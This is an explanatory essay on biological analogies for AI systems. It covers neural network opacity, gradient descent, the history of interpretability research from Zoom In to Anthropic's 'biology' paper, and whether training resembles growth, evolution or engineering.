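# Biological analogies for AI systems: what they say about opacity, emergent behaviour and how to study learned systems

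## In what sense do the makers of an AI system not understand it?

Biological analogies for AI systems compare neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with living things, including cells, organisms, brains and species. Researchers use them to describe how networks come about (many of them say networks are grown rather than built) and to recommend ways of studying them. Most of the analogies start from the observation that the people who make a network cannot say in any detail how it does what it does. This is odd for a human artefact. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott draws a contrast with a toaster oven. He doesn't know exactly how one works, but he takes it for granted that somebody does.

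Ordinary software mostly meets that expectation. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave two examples in an April 2025 essay. A video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, because a person programmed it to. A programmer who wonders why the tip button appears can find the instruction in the code that draws it, read the condition attached to it, and change it. Large programs do surprise the people who wrote them, and a bug can take weeks to find, but the programmer can eventually trace it to a line that somebody wrote.

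Most of what a neural network does cannot be traced to a line of code that someone wrote. Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes an early case. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee by letting it record camera images along with his own driving. One day the vehicle swerved as it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Although he had programmed the system himself, he found the fault only after testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the bridge's appearance disrupted its steering.

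### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers that represent the brightness of pixels or pieces of text. The network multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, then repeats the process in each layer until it produces an output. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. Training is the search for weights that produce useful output, since random weights produce rubbish.

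The search uses a score called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent.

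The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and turns an input x into the output wx. Suppose w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3. The output is 1, which misses by 2, so the squared error is 4. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (output − target) × x, which here comes to 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. With a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.1, the update is

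new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The output is now 2.6 and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.16. Another step takes w to 1.46 and the error to 0.0064, and further steps bring w arbitrarily close to 1.5.

Nobody had to work out beforehand that the weight should be 1.5. In this case, though, anyone who looks at the weight afterwards can tell that the computation is multiplication by 1.5.

That stops being true as soon as there are two weights in a row, so that the output is w₁ × w₂ × x. The gradient for each weight now contains the other, so the right change to either depends on the other's current value. Many pairs also work equally well, because the weights affect the output only through their product, and neither means anything by itself. If training starts from 1 and 0.5 and moves in small steps, it settles near 1.39 and 1.08; if it starts from 0.5 and 1, it ends with the same two numbers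 in reverse order.

The whole procedure remains short even for a language model. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. It trains on 32,000 first names to predict the next character of each name. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the character that came next. Random guessing among the 27 possibilities (26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name) gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, the loss falls to about 2.37, and the program generates plausible invented names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Karpathy's script uses a refinement of plain gradient descent that keeps running averages of recent gradients, but it works on the same principle as the one-weight example. His model has 4,192 weights. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion, and current large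 models have hundreds of billions, all adjusted repeatedly in this way. Karpathy says that everything the larger systems add to his 200 lines is there for efficiency.

Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines after taking a course, but the paper says our understanding of the millions of weights the code produces is far shallower. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning that may be much simpler than the results.

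### What developers know and what they do not

The makers of a network therefore know a great deal about it. They chose its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), assembled the data, and set the loss and the learning rule, and they can print out every weight. They also designed the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, in which they teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for working through hard problems step by step. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, a 2024 philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, also treats the training procedure as transparent and the trained network as opaque. OpenAI makes a similar distinction about its own models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

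Trott sorts what is missing into two gaps. One concerns abilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, and along the way it becomes sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, even what a character in a story knows or does not know. Nobody trained it to do those things specifically, and no one has a thorough account of which abilities to expect from a given training run, or why. (Trott adds that it is a hard question in its own right whether the tests for such abilities measure what they are supposed to.)

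When training ends, researchers also do not know which components of a language model serve which behaviour, or how. They know roughly what each type of component is for and exactly what arithmetic each one performs, but they have to investigate the trained model to connect the two. Sometimes they succeed, and in a number of language models they have found a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. Even in the best cases, Trott writes, they usually cannot be certain that they have identified the right function.

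He illustrates this with an imagined machine. Somebody builds a contraption of cogs and levers that adjusts itself, and trains it to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes in response to certain inputs. It gets very good at this. Then the builders notice that it has also begun to drive, moving forward and backward in ways that suit the inputs. They have some hypotheses about why and are making some progress in working out which cogs are responsible, but they planned none of it. The fumes stand for next-word prediction, and the driving for everything else that language models turned out to do. Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor of growth because it quickly explains how people can create a thing without fully understanding it, but leaves out what they do not understand.

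Not everyone accepts that there is a gap in understanding. Trott reports that a reviewer criticised one of his manuscripts because science already knows, more or less, how these models work, which made further research on their mechanisms unnecessary. The reviewer would be right if knowing the arithmetic were enough to understand a model. Two experiments from November 2026 bear on this. In both, a capable reader received all the weights of a small network and had to say what the network did.

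*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of two origins. Some came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that can write out the weights of a small network directly, without training. Its network for the computer game Breakout has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are not zero. Two AI models, which could analyse these weights but not run the network, independently translated them into ordinary Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The design was legible. A pair of units registers the ball's direction, four more work out where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer sends the paddle there.

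The other networks had learned to play new games by training. Astra used their weights to recover the layout of the board, such as the nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed how the games work. It inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and whack. The comparison is imperfect because the models that decompiled the Breakout network could use Python on the weights, while Astra had no tools when it read the trained networks. But the trained Breakout networks look very different from the decompiled one even at a glance, since nearly all their weights are in use and most are small.

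Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The model was good at local arithmetic and worked out, for instance, that one network had gone through only about three training updates. But it relied on famous datasets to explain what the networks were for. It mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal pictures. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a network trained on a well-known set of vehicle and animal images, the model still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the original dataset's order, which was now wrong.

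These studies are exploratory, with Ahmed's based mostly on single runs, and human researchers have a big advantage over such a reader because they can run the network and watch its activations. The results therefore don't show a limit on what anyone could find out. They do count against the reviewer, because the reader had a complete list of the weights and could do the arithmetic, but was still often wrong about what the network does.

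Astra's skill at writing weights is an example of the gap in makers' knowledge of a system's abilities. Researchers at MIT, not OpenAI, were the first to report it, and as far as Goworek and colleagues can tell, nobody set out to build it. They suspect it was a by-product of training on coding tasks, but they cannot see how OpenAI trains its models and acknowledge that the training may have included similar exercises. In everyday talk about AI, people call an ability "emergent" when nobody programmed or predicted it. Trott avoids this loose use because emergence also has technical definitions that language models may not meet.

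### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

"Nobody understands it" can describe several problems, some of which are easy to fix. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why a machine-learning system may be opaque to someone. A company may be keeping it secret. The person may lack the technical training to read it. Or its mathematics, which involves a huge number of dimensions, may not match the way people reason, even if they are experts.

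Secrecy is one source of opacity, since outsiders have neither the weights of ChatGPT nor a full account of its training. But OpenAI's staff have both, and some other developers publish their weights. Technical training is also available, and a determined beginner can learn to understand 200 lines of Python. Access and training don't remove Burrell's remaining kind of opacity, in which someone has full access to a system's numbers but doesn't know what computation they carry out. This is the kind that matters for the comparison with biology.

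The makers of a trained neural network cannot follow every step of its computation, and they also do not know which algorithm it is running. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing with computer simulations in mind, called a computation epistemically opaque when it has more relevant steps than a human can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies his definition both to neural networks and to simulations of the matter around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Nobody can follow such a simulation step by step, but physicists chose its equations and programmers wrote its routines, so they know which algorithm is running. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, and attributes the problem to the fact that the algorithm develops during training without anyone specifying it.

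People want a description of a network that they can reason about, even if the list of weights is arguably the algorithm itself. Lillicrap and Kording suggest testing whether a field has such a description by asking whether it would let programmers construct a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training. The Turing Institute team behind the Breakout experiment tried something close to this when it asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing Astra the images. The networks got 49.6% right on average. A trained network of the same shape got 96.7%, and a crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%. A short program can play Breakout well by tracking the ball and moving under it, but nobody has a comparable program for telling a 4 from a 9.

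Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, seem at first to deny all this. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and they name complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory. Their reason is that the ingredients of training are all explicit: the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, which for gradient descent reads

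θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradients of the loss. It is the one-weight update from above, written for any number of weights. Researchers can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which is more than scientists can do with most complicated systems in nature. What makes the process hard is that all these quantities interact, and that the data are themselves too intricate for anyone to have characterised simply.

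The conflict is mostly about the word "opacity". Simon and colleagues use it to mean that something is hidden, and they are right that nothing is hidden. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, also start from full access, but use the word for the lack of understanding that remains. They distinguish prediction opacity (not knowing what patterns in the world a trained network encodes) from learning opacity (not understanding how the weights evolved during training). They argue that complexity is a source of learning opacity, and trace it to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, each update depends on the outcome of earlier ones, and the path depends on the data. The network with two weights already shows the first property.

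Researchers disagree about whether this difficulty can be overcome. Simon and colleagues expect the complexity to conceal regularities that a physics-like theory can capture. Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a training process without the properties that cause it would no longer learn in the same way. But the theory Simon and colleagues envisage mainly concerns coarse statistics of training, such as how the loss falls as a network grows. Even if it fully explained those statistics, it might not have helped Pomerleau discover that his network was steering by the grass.

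## Where did the comparison with biology come from?

Comparisons between computers and living things are about as old as electronic computers. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches. Two years later John von Neumann used their idealised neurons to describe a computer, whose parts he called organs. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the layers of an image-recognition network on their findings. Neuroscientists, in turn, now use artificial vision networks to model how biological neurons respond to images. But none of this required anyone to study a computer program the way a biologist studies an organism.

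In their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, *Computer science as empirical inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called "the programmed, living machine" the organism that computer scientists study. They meant that computer science is an experimental subject, in which people build a program and run it to find out what it does. They also wanted the subject to have short, general laws, and one of their models was the cell doctrine, which says that the cell is the basic building block of every living organism. People had designed both the machines and the programs they described, so a researcher could easily open them up and relate their structure to their behaviour. Researchers can open up trained networks too, but relating structure to behaviour has turned out to be harder.

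By the 2010s many researchers were uncomfortable with how poorly they understood their own methods. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at the field's main conference for a ten-year-old paper, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced useful results in metallurgy, glassmaking and dyeing, but alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi complained that researchers adopted techniques without knowing why they helped, and he asked for simple experiments and simple theorems. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, as they did with the steam engine.

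Chris Olah shared some of Rahimi's discomfort but looked to biology for help. Olah had worked at Google and then led a team at OpenAI on interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post that he presents as his own interpretation of long exchanges with Olah. In this account, machine learning researchers got credit for beating the best score on a benchmark but little for understanding why anything worked. Olah had founded an online journal, Distill, partly to change that. It published explanations and visualisations, and it had enough of the features of an academic journal for its articles to count towards a researcher's career.

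Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists (who study how genes, proteins and cells interact as networks). They already knew how to trace circuits, spot recurring patterns and judge the evidence for them, and Olah expected them to find experiments on artificial networks much easier. His eventual aim was for people to design networks deliberately, by understanding why they work. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood, where people who have never seen a structural analysis don't notice that it is missing.

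### *Zoom In* and the cell theory

In March 2020 Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI turned these hopes into a research programme in *Zoom In*, an essay published in Distill (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020). They began with the microscope, writing that new tools for seeing finer detail have often changed what scientists study as well as how precisely they study it. With microscopes, for example, biologists could study cells as well as whole animals. Olah and colleagues thought that something similar, if more modest, might be happening with neural networks. Most interpretability research had looked for a simple explanation of a network's whole behaviour, but they had spent thousands of hours studying the individual neurons of InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories, and the weights between them.

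They modelled the statement of their findings on Theodor Schwann, one of the founders of cell theory. In 1839 Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. The claim about crystals was "horribly wrong", as Olah and colleagues put it. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow argued successfully that cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues made three claims of their own:

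- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, often just a single neuron, that responds to some describable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called this universality.

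These do not match Schwann's claims one for one. The authors mainly took from him the idea that it is worth stating a strong version of a belief even if it may turn out to be wrong, as his claim about crystals did. They called their own claims speculative and acknowledged that some had less support than others. Their evidence for universality was anecdotal, and they said that research on circuits could survive if universality were false, although it might then have to concentrate on a few important networks.

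The idea borrowed from systems biology, the motif, was more practical. A motif is a small wiring pattern that recurs throughout a large network, such as the network of genes that switch one another on and off. In one common motif, gene A switches on gene B, and gene C responds only when both are active, so a brief activation of A has no effect on C. Once biologists understand this motif, they have a starting point for studying other places where it appears.

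Olah and colleagues saw recurring patterns in InceptionV1 too. The network recognises dogs' heads using two chains of neurons, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The chains inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both orientations. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases" and suspected that such motifs might matter more in the long run than individual circuits. If they are right, the comparison with biology would save work, because researchers would not have to decipher a huge network connection by connection.

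The team also took methods from neuroscience. They offered seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and several used classic tests from vision research, such as presenting artificial curves at many angles. They thought the arguments together met the standards of evidence in neuroscience. Neuroscientists had also criticised their earlier work. In the essay, the team thanks one of them, Brian Wandell, for pressing them in 2019 about not using one of the classic tests, the tuning curve, which plots how strongly a neuron responds as the stimulus changes.

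### Can a qualitative finding be science?

*Zoom In* ends by mentioning "some anxiety" among interpretability researchers that other people do not take them seriously, because their work is too qualitative to be scientific. Olah later began a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, by recalling that a colleague of many years had once told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah suspected that quite a few people believed this and were too polite to say it.

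The essay answers the worry partly with an idea from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn distinguished "normal science", in which researchers share a paradigm, from periods in which they have none. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, had suggested to the team that interpretability had no shared paradigm. Its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Those from machine learning often wanted a benchmark for explanations, while some from human-computer interaction wanted to test whether explanations helped users.

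Olah and colleagues proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that could turn out to be false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The drawback is that such claims cover only a tiny part of the network.

This is the strongest part of their case, and it hardly depends on biology, because a prediction about edited weights can fail whether or not a network resembles an organism. Kuhn gives the field less support, because a field without a paradigm may be about to develop one or may remain without one. *Zoom In* also notes that researchers in this state struggle to be productive.

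According to the essay, the microscope languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The essay also says that the discovery of cells changed the world even though it was qualitative. The actual history was slower than this suggests. In 1665 Hooke drew the empty walls in a slice of cork, without knowing that all organisms consist of cells. Schwann made his claims 174 years later. In the 1690s Hooke complained that almost nobody except Antonie van Leeuwenhoek still made serious use of the microscope. Someone could therefore accept the comparison in full and still expect interpretability to take a very long time to produce useful results.

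Olah returned to the subject in March 2024 in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, written with Adam Jermyn, a colleague at Anthropic, which Olah co-founded. They argue that in a young field, quantitative research can be less rigorous than qualitative research. A researcher may measure a score carefully, with error bars, when the real doubt is whether the score tracks the property it is meant to track. In an example from their own group, summary statistics made one change to their method for finding features look promising, and the researchers realised the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves.

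Without statistics, a researcher needs another way to tell a discovery from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be the product of chance or of the instrument. Hooke's cells qualify because a flawed lens can distort an image but cannot fill it with neat rows of compartments. The cells would qualify even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn think the weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1 also qualify. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, can seem highly structured too, but their appearance alone is not enough because most of the structure may come from the picture.

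The signal of structure is a reasonable test of whether something is there, but a much weaker test of what it is. Schwann and his colleague Matthias Schleiden were looking at real cells through decent microscopes when they wrongly concluded that cells formed like crystals. Counting did not help Hooke much either. He estimated that a cubic inch of cork held more than 1.2 billion cells, but still did not know what a cell was. Olah and Jermyn accept some of this, allowing that people could argue over the interpretation of the curve detectors' weights and warning that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their argument shows that a finding without numbers can be real, which is enough to rebut the colleague who dismissed the whole field. But it gives no way to separate interpretability findings that are real observations, like Hooke's cells, from those that are mistaken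 explanations, like Schwann's crystals.

### From cells to "grown more than built"

Distill stopped publishing in 2021, and Olah's group at Anthropic began publishing on its own website. In March 2025 the group released a long paper titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. *Zoom In* had compared tools and building blocks, and the new paper added a comparison of origins. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the mechanisms it has produced are spectacularly intricate, and that the same seems to hold for the simple training algorithms people design and the mechanisms those algorithms produce.

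The split between this paper and a companion paper also followed biology. The companion describes the new instrument, a method for tracing how features influence one another while the model responds to a prompt. *On the Biology* reports what the researchers saw with it, case by case. In one case, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, apparently through an intermediate step that represents Texas.

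The authors also used the microscope comparison to describe the method's limits. "Like any microscope," they wrote, "our tools are limited in what they can see." The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper's examples come from these successes. They warned readers not to take the comparison of features with cells too literally, since cells are well defined and features are not. Five years after *Zoom In*, they still described the field as "pre-paradigmatic", and they defended descriptive work by arguing that it had led to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

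Lindsey and colleagues also wrote that a microscope's usefulness ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible. But people could check many early microscope discoveries in some other way, if only with a different microscope. A new instrument for looking into networks needs an independent check too. Otherwise, its users will be judging it by findings they know only through it. Lindsey and colleagues did run such a check, by altering features in the original model and observing whether the output changed as they expected.

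The remark that AI systems are grown reached a wider public the following month through Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which explains why AI companies do not understand their own products. Amodei credited his friend and co-founder Olah with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis, which settles roughly where the plant will go but not its exact shape. A developer likewise picks the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. Amodei's other examples of things that people understand in principle but not in detail include economies and snowflakes, so his point does not depend on the thing being alive.

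The wording is older than its use for neural networks. In *No Silver Bullet*, a well-known essay on why software projects go wrong, the software engineer Fred Brooks (1987) wrote of the brain, "The secret is that it is grown, not built." He thought that programs had become too complicated for anyone to specify correctly in advance, and recommended that programmers get a very simple version running and then add to it piece by piece. Brooks meant growing as a way of organising human labour, in which a person still wrote every line, whereas Amodei uses the same verb for a process in which nobody writes the part that matters. Amodei does not mention Brooks or trace the saying further back than Olah, and the image is obvious enough that people could have thought of it independently.

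By writing "more than", Amodei allowed for the parts of a model that people do design. That qualification is missing from "The new biologists", Will Douglas Heaven's January 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. The issue also named mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for features and circuits, as one of the year's ten breakthroughs. Heaven writes that large language models "are not actually built" and attributes to Joshua Batson, one of the leaders of Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the view that they are "grown—or evolved". Batson also told Heaven that tracing activations through a model is a biological type of analysis and is "not like math or physics".

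Heaven conveys the scale of these systems well by noting that the weights of a model with 200 billion of them, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. But his claim that the learning algorithm which sets the weights is itself too complicated to follow is misleading. The algorithm fits easily into Karpathy's 200 lines of code, but nobody can follow its effect on billions of weights over a whole training run. Lindsey and colleagues had distinguished the algorithm from its effect, and their comparison with evolution depends on that distinction.

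### Who talks this way

Of the four researchers Heaven quotes, only Batson compares the work with biology, although the article's headline suggests a whole school of biologists of AI. Dan Mossing and Bowen Baker of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describe what they did in everyday language. Heaven himself supplies the "city-size xenomorphs" and the comparison of weights to a skeleton. Olah had already used the image of an alien, however. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism with the abilities of these models had landed on Earth, and said that everybody would be scrambling to find out how it worked.

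Most of the people who brought biology into the field were not biologists. *Zoom In* was written by people with backgrounds in machine learning, mathematics, software and data visualisation, and it credits Nick Cammarata with the connection to systems biology. Researchers with training in the life sciences became more prominent later, much as Olah had hoped in 2019. Jack Lindsey, the first author of *On the Biology*, has a doctorate in neuroscience. Batson is a mathematician who had worked at a biomedical research institute, and Amodei did his doctorate in biophysics. Mossing also came from neuroscience but does not use the comparison in Heaven's article, so training alone does not explain who uses it.

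Nanda joined Olah's project at Anthropic, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), and went on to lead similar research at DeepMind. He is now less hopeful about the field's original ambition of fully explaining how models work. "I don't think it has gone super well," he told MIT Technology Review, although he thinks researchers can do many useful things without understanding every detail. Others, such as Simon, Kunin and colleagues, look to physics rather than biology.

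Even Olah does most of his explaining with a comparison to software rather than biology. In his talk about looking inside networks, he likens a trained network to a compiled program (the machine instructions a computer runs) that never had human-readable source code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and features to the variables. The job of interpretability is to recover something like the source code. He calls this "a pretty deep analogy" and builds the technical part of the talk on it.

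In the talk, he brings up biology to keep people from giving up. He says nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology that cells are impossible to understand, and the same should go for neural networks. He returns to biology at the end, when he explains what drives him "at an emotional level". He suggests that the elegance of machine learning may be more like that of biology than that of mathematics or physics, because a simple process, evolution or gradient descent, creates an abundance of beautiful structure. He calls his faith that this structure is there for anyone who makes the effort to find it "only perhaps semi-rational".

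## Is training more like growth, evolution or engineering?

Batson's phrase "grown—or evolved" conflates two processes that biologists distinguish. An organism grows from egg to adult following a genome it has from the start, whereas evolution changes the genomes of a population over many generations.

Training differs from growth in that the data decide most of what a network becomes. Soil, water and light affect how tall and straight an oak grows, but no soil will turn an acorn into a birch. The closest thing a network has to a genome is the code that sets out its architecture and learning rule. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), by the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, calls the architecture a "digital genome". The training data would then be the soil and the weather, but they have a much larger effect. Karpathy's 200-line Python program generates made-up first names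 because he trained the model on first names, and the same code trained on a list of Dutch villages would generate made-up village names.

Growth also has no counterpart to the loss. The cells of an embryo divide and specialise in response to their genes and to signals from their neighbours. Nothing measures how far the embryo is from a finished animal and works out a correction for each cell, as a training program does for every weight at every step. A network also doesn't usually get bigger during training, since all its weights are there from the start, set to random numbers. The comparison holds only for Amodei's point about the gardener, who sets the conditions and gets a result whose details nobody chose.

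### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ from one another, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think language model training fits this description. In their account, the random starting weights supply the variation and each gradient step is a small mutation. Human text is the environment, and a model "survives" if it predicts the text well. Later training on people's ratings of the model's answers adds another filter, which they compare to sexual selection.

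Ordinary training doesn't fit their own definition of evolution, which requires "blind variation and environmental selection operating over populations across generations", because a training run has only one network. They treat all the possible settings of the weights as the population, but only one of those settings exists at any time. Each update starts from the weights that the previous update left, which loosely resembles inheritance, but training has no counterpart to selection. The training program computes a correction and applies it to the network it has, and never compares rival networks and discards the losers. Chance does play a part, since the program usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data (hence the name stochastic gradient descent), but this adds noise to a computed direction and does not make the direction random.

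The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro want to show that language models are no evidence against Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with much of their grammar. They may be able to do this without comparing training to evolution. They estimate that a person would have to read without a break for about 2,855 years to get through the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so training is unlike the way a child learns language.

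The process between training runs is closer to evolution. Developers try out variations in architecture, data and settings, copy the ones that work and drop the rest. But they choose many of the variations for a reason and select with a purpose, so selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection.

### What a direction is worth

Researchers can also train a network by real mutation and selection, changing the weights at random and keeping any change that improves the score. This works well enough for small networks, but a model that the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 shows why it becomes so inefficient for large ones.

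Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point in the space is the best possible combination of traits, and the organism is at a distance d from it. A mutation is a step of length s in a random direction, and it helps if it ends closer to the optimum. If θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum, the squared distance after the step is

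d² − 2ds cos θ + s²

This is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than s/(2d). If the step is a fifth of the distance to the optimum, cos θ has to exceed 0.1, so the step must point within about 84 degrees of the direction of the optimum. In two dimensions 47% of random steps meet this condition, and in three dimensions 45% do.

With many dimensions it becomes hard, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the optimum. The typical size of cos θ is about 1/√n, and √n × cos θ follows the familiar bell curve closely. (Simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes from a reading group at Ghent University, show that the match is already very good at n = 10.) The probability that a random step helps is therefore about

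1 − Φ(s√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of the bell curve that lies below x. For n = 100 and s/d = 0.2, the expression in brackets is 1 and the probability is 16%. For n = 10,000 it is 10, and the probability is less than one in 10²³.

Shorter steps bring the chance of improvement back towards one half, but each successful step then makes less progress. Even a search over n weights that always used the best step length and kept every step that helped would need about 3.4 × n attempts to halve its distance from the optimum. That is 340 attempts for n = 100, 34,000 for n = 10,000, and more than five billion for the 1.6 billion weights of GPT-2.

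Gradient descent can be run on the same landscape. Let the loss be Σw², the sum of the squares of all the weights, which is the squared distance from an optimum where every weight is zero. The gradient for each weight is 2w, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the update is

new w = w − 0.25 × 2w = 0.5w

A single gradient step halves every weight, and so halves the distance to the optimum, whether there are a hundred weights or a billion. Computing the gradient typically takes only a few times as much computation as computing the loss. A random trial provides less information, because it shows only whether one particular change to all the weights raised or lowered the loss, while the gradient gives a separate correction for every weight.

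The example favours gradient descent because the loss in it curves equally in all directions. If the loss is instead w₁² + 100w₂², a rate of 0.25 multiplies w₂ by −49 at every step, and the error grows rapidly. The rate has to stay below 0.01, and then w₁ shrinks by less than 2% per step. So gradient descent can be slow as well, but here the uneven curvature slows it down, and adding more weights with the same curvatures would not make it slower.

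Fisher's model is also a simplification, with a single optimum and mutations that each affect every trait. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, point out that complexity hinders adaptation less if each mutation affects only some of the traits. Selection in real populations also acts on many mutations at once, although many of the useful ones are lost by chance. Those that bring small improvements are the most likely to be lost. Fisher had concluded that adaptation consists of very small steps, but Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, recounts how the geneticist Motoo Kimura took this loss into account and showed that mutations of intermediate size matter most. Still, some of the model's broad predictions have held up. Tenaillon (2014), reviewing the evidence in *The Utility of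 Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, describes experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations helped very unfit strains and researchers found none that helped the fittest.

Training is therefore not a blind search, and arguments about AI that rely on evolution being slow or wasteful don't carry over. It also differs from ordinary engineering, where engineers draw a bridge before building it, because the gradient contains no plan of the finished network. It describes only which small changes would reduce the loss, given the current weights and data.

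### Tinkering

Training and evolution share this lack of a plan, which is why Lindsey and colleagues could reasonably compare their intricate products. Both processes reward results without specifying how to achieve them, and both produce traits that were not selected for. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and the colour itself need not have helped our ancestors. Astra's ability to write out the weights of a network may be a similar by-product.

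In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob argued that natural selection works less like an engineer, who orders materials and tools to suit a plan, than like a tinkerer, who uses whatever is at hand. Jacob's examples include the lung, which began as a piece of a fish's gullet, and the human brain, in which newer structures sit on top of much older ones that still work.

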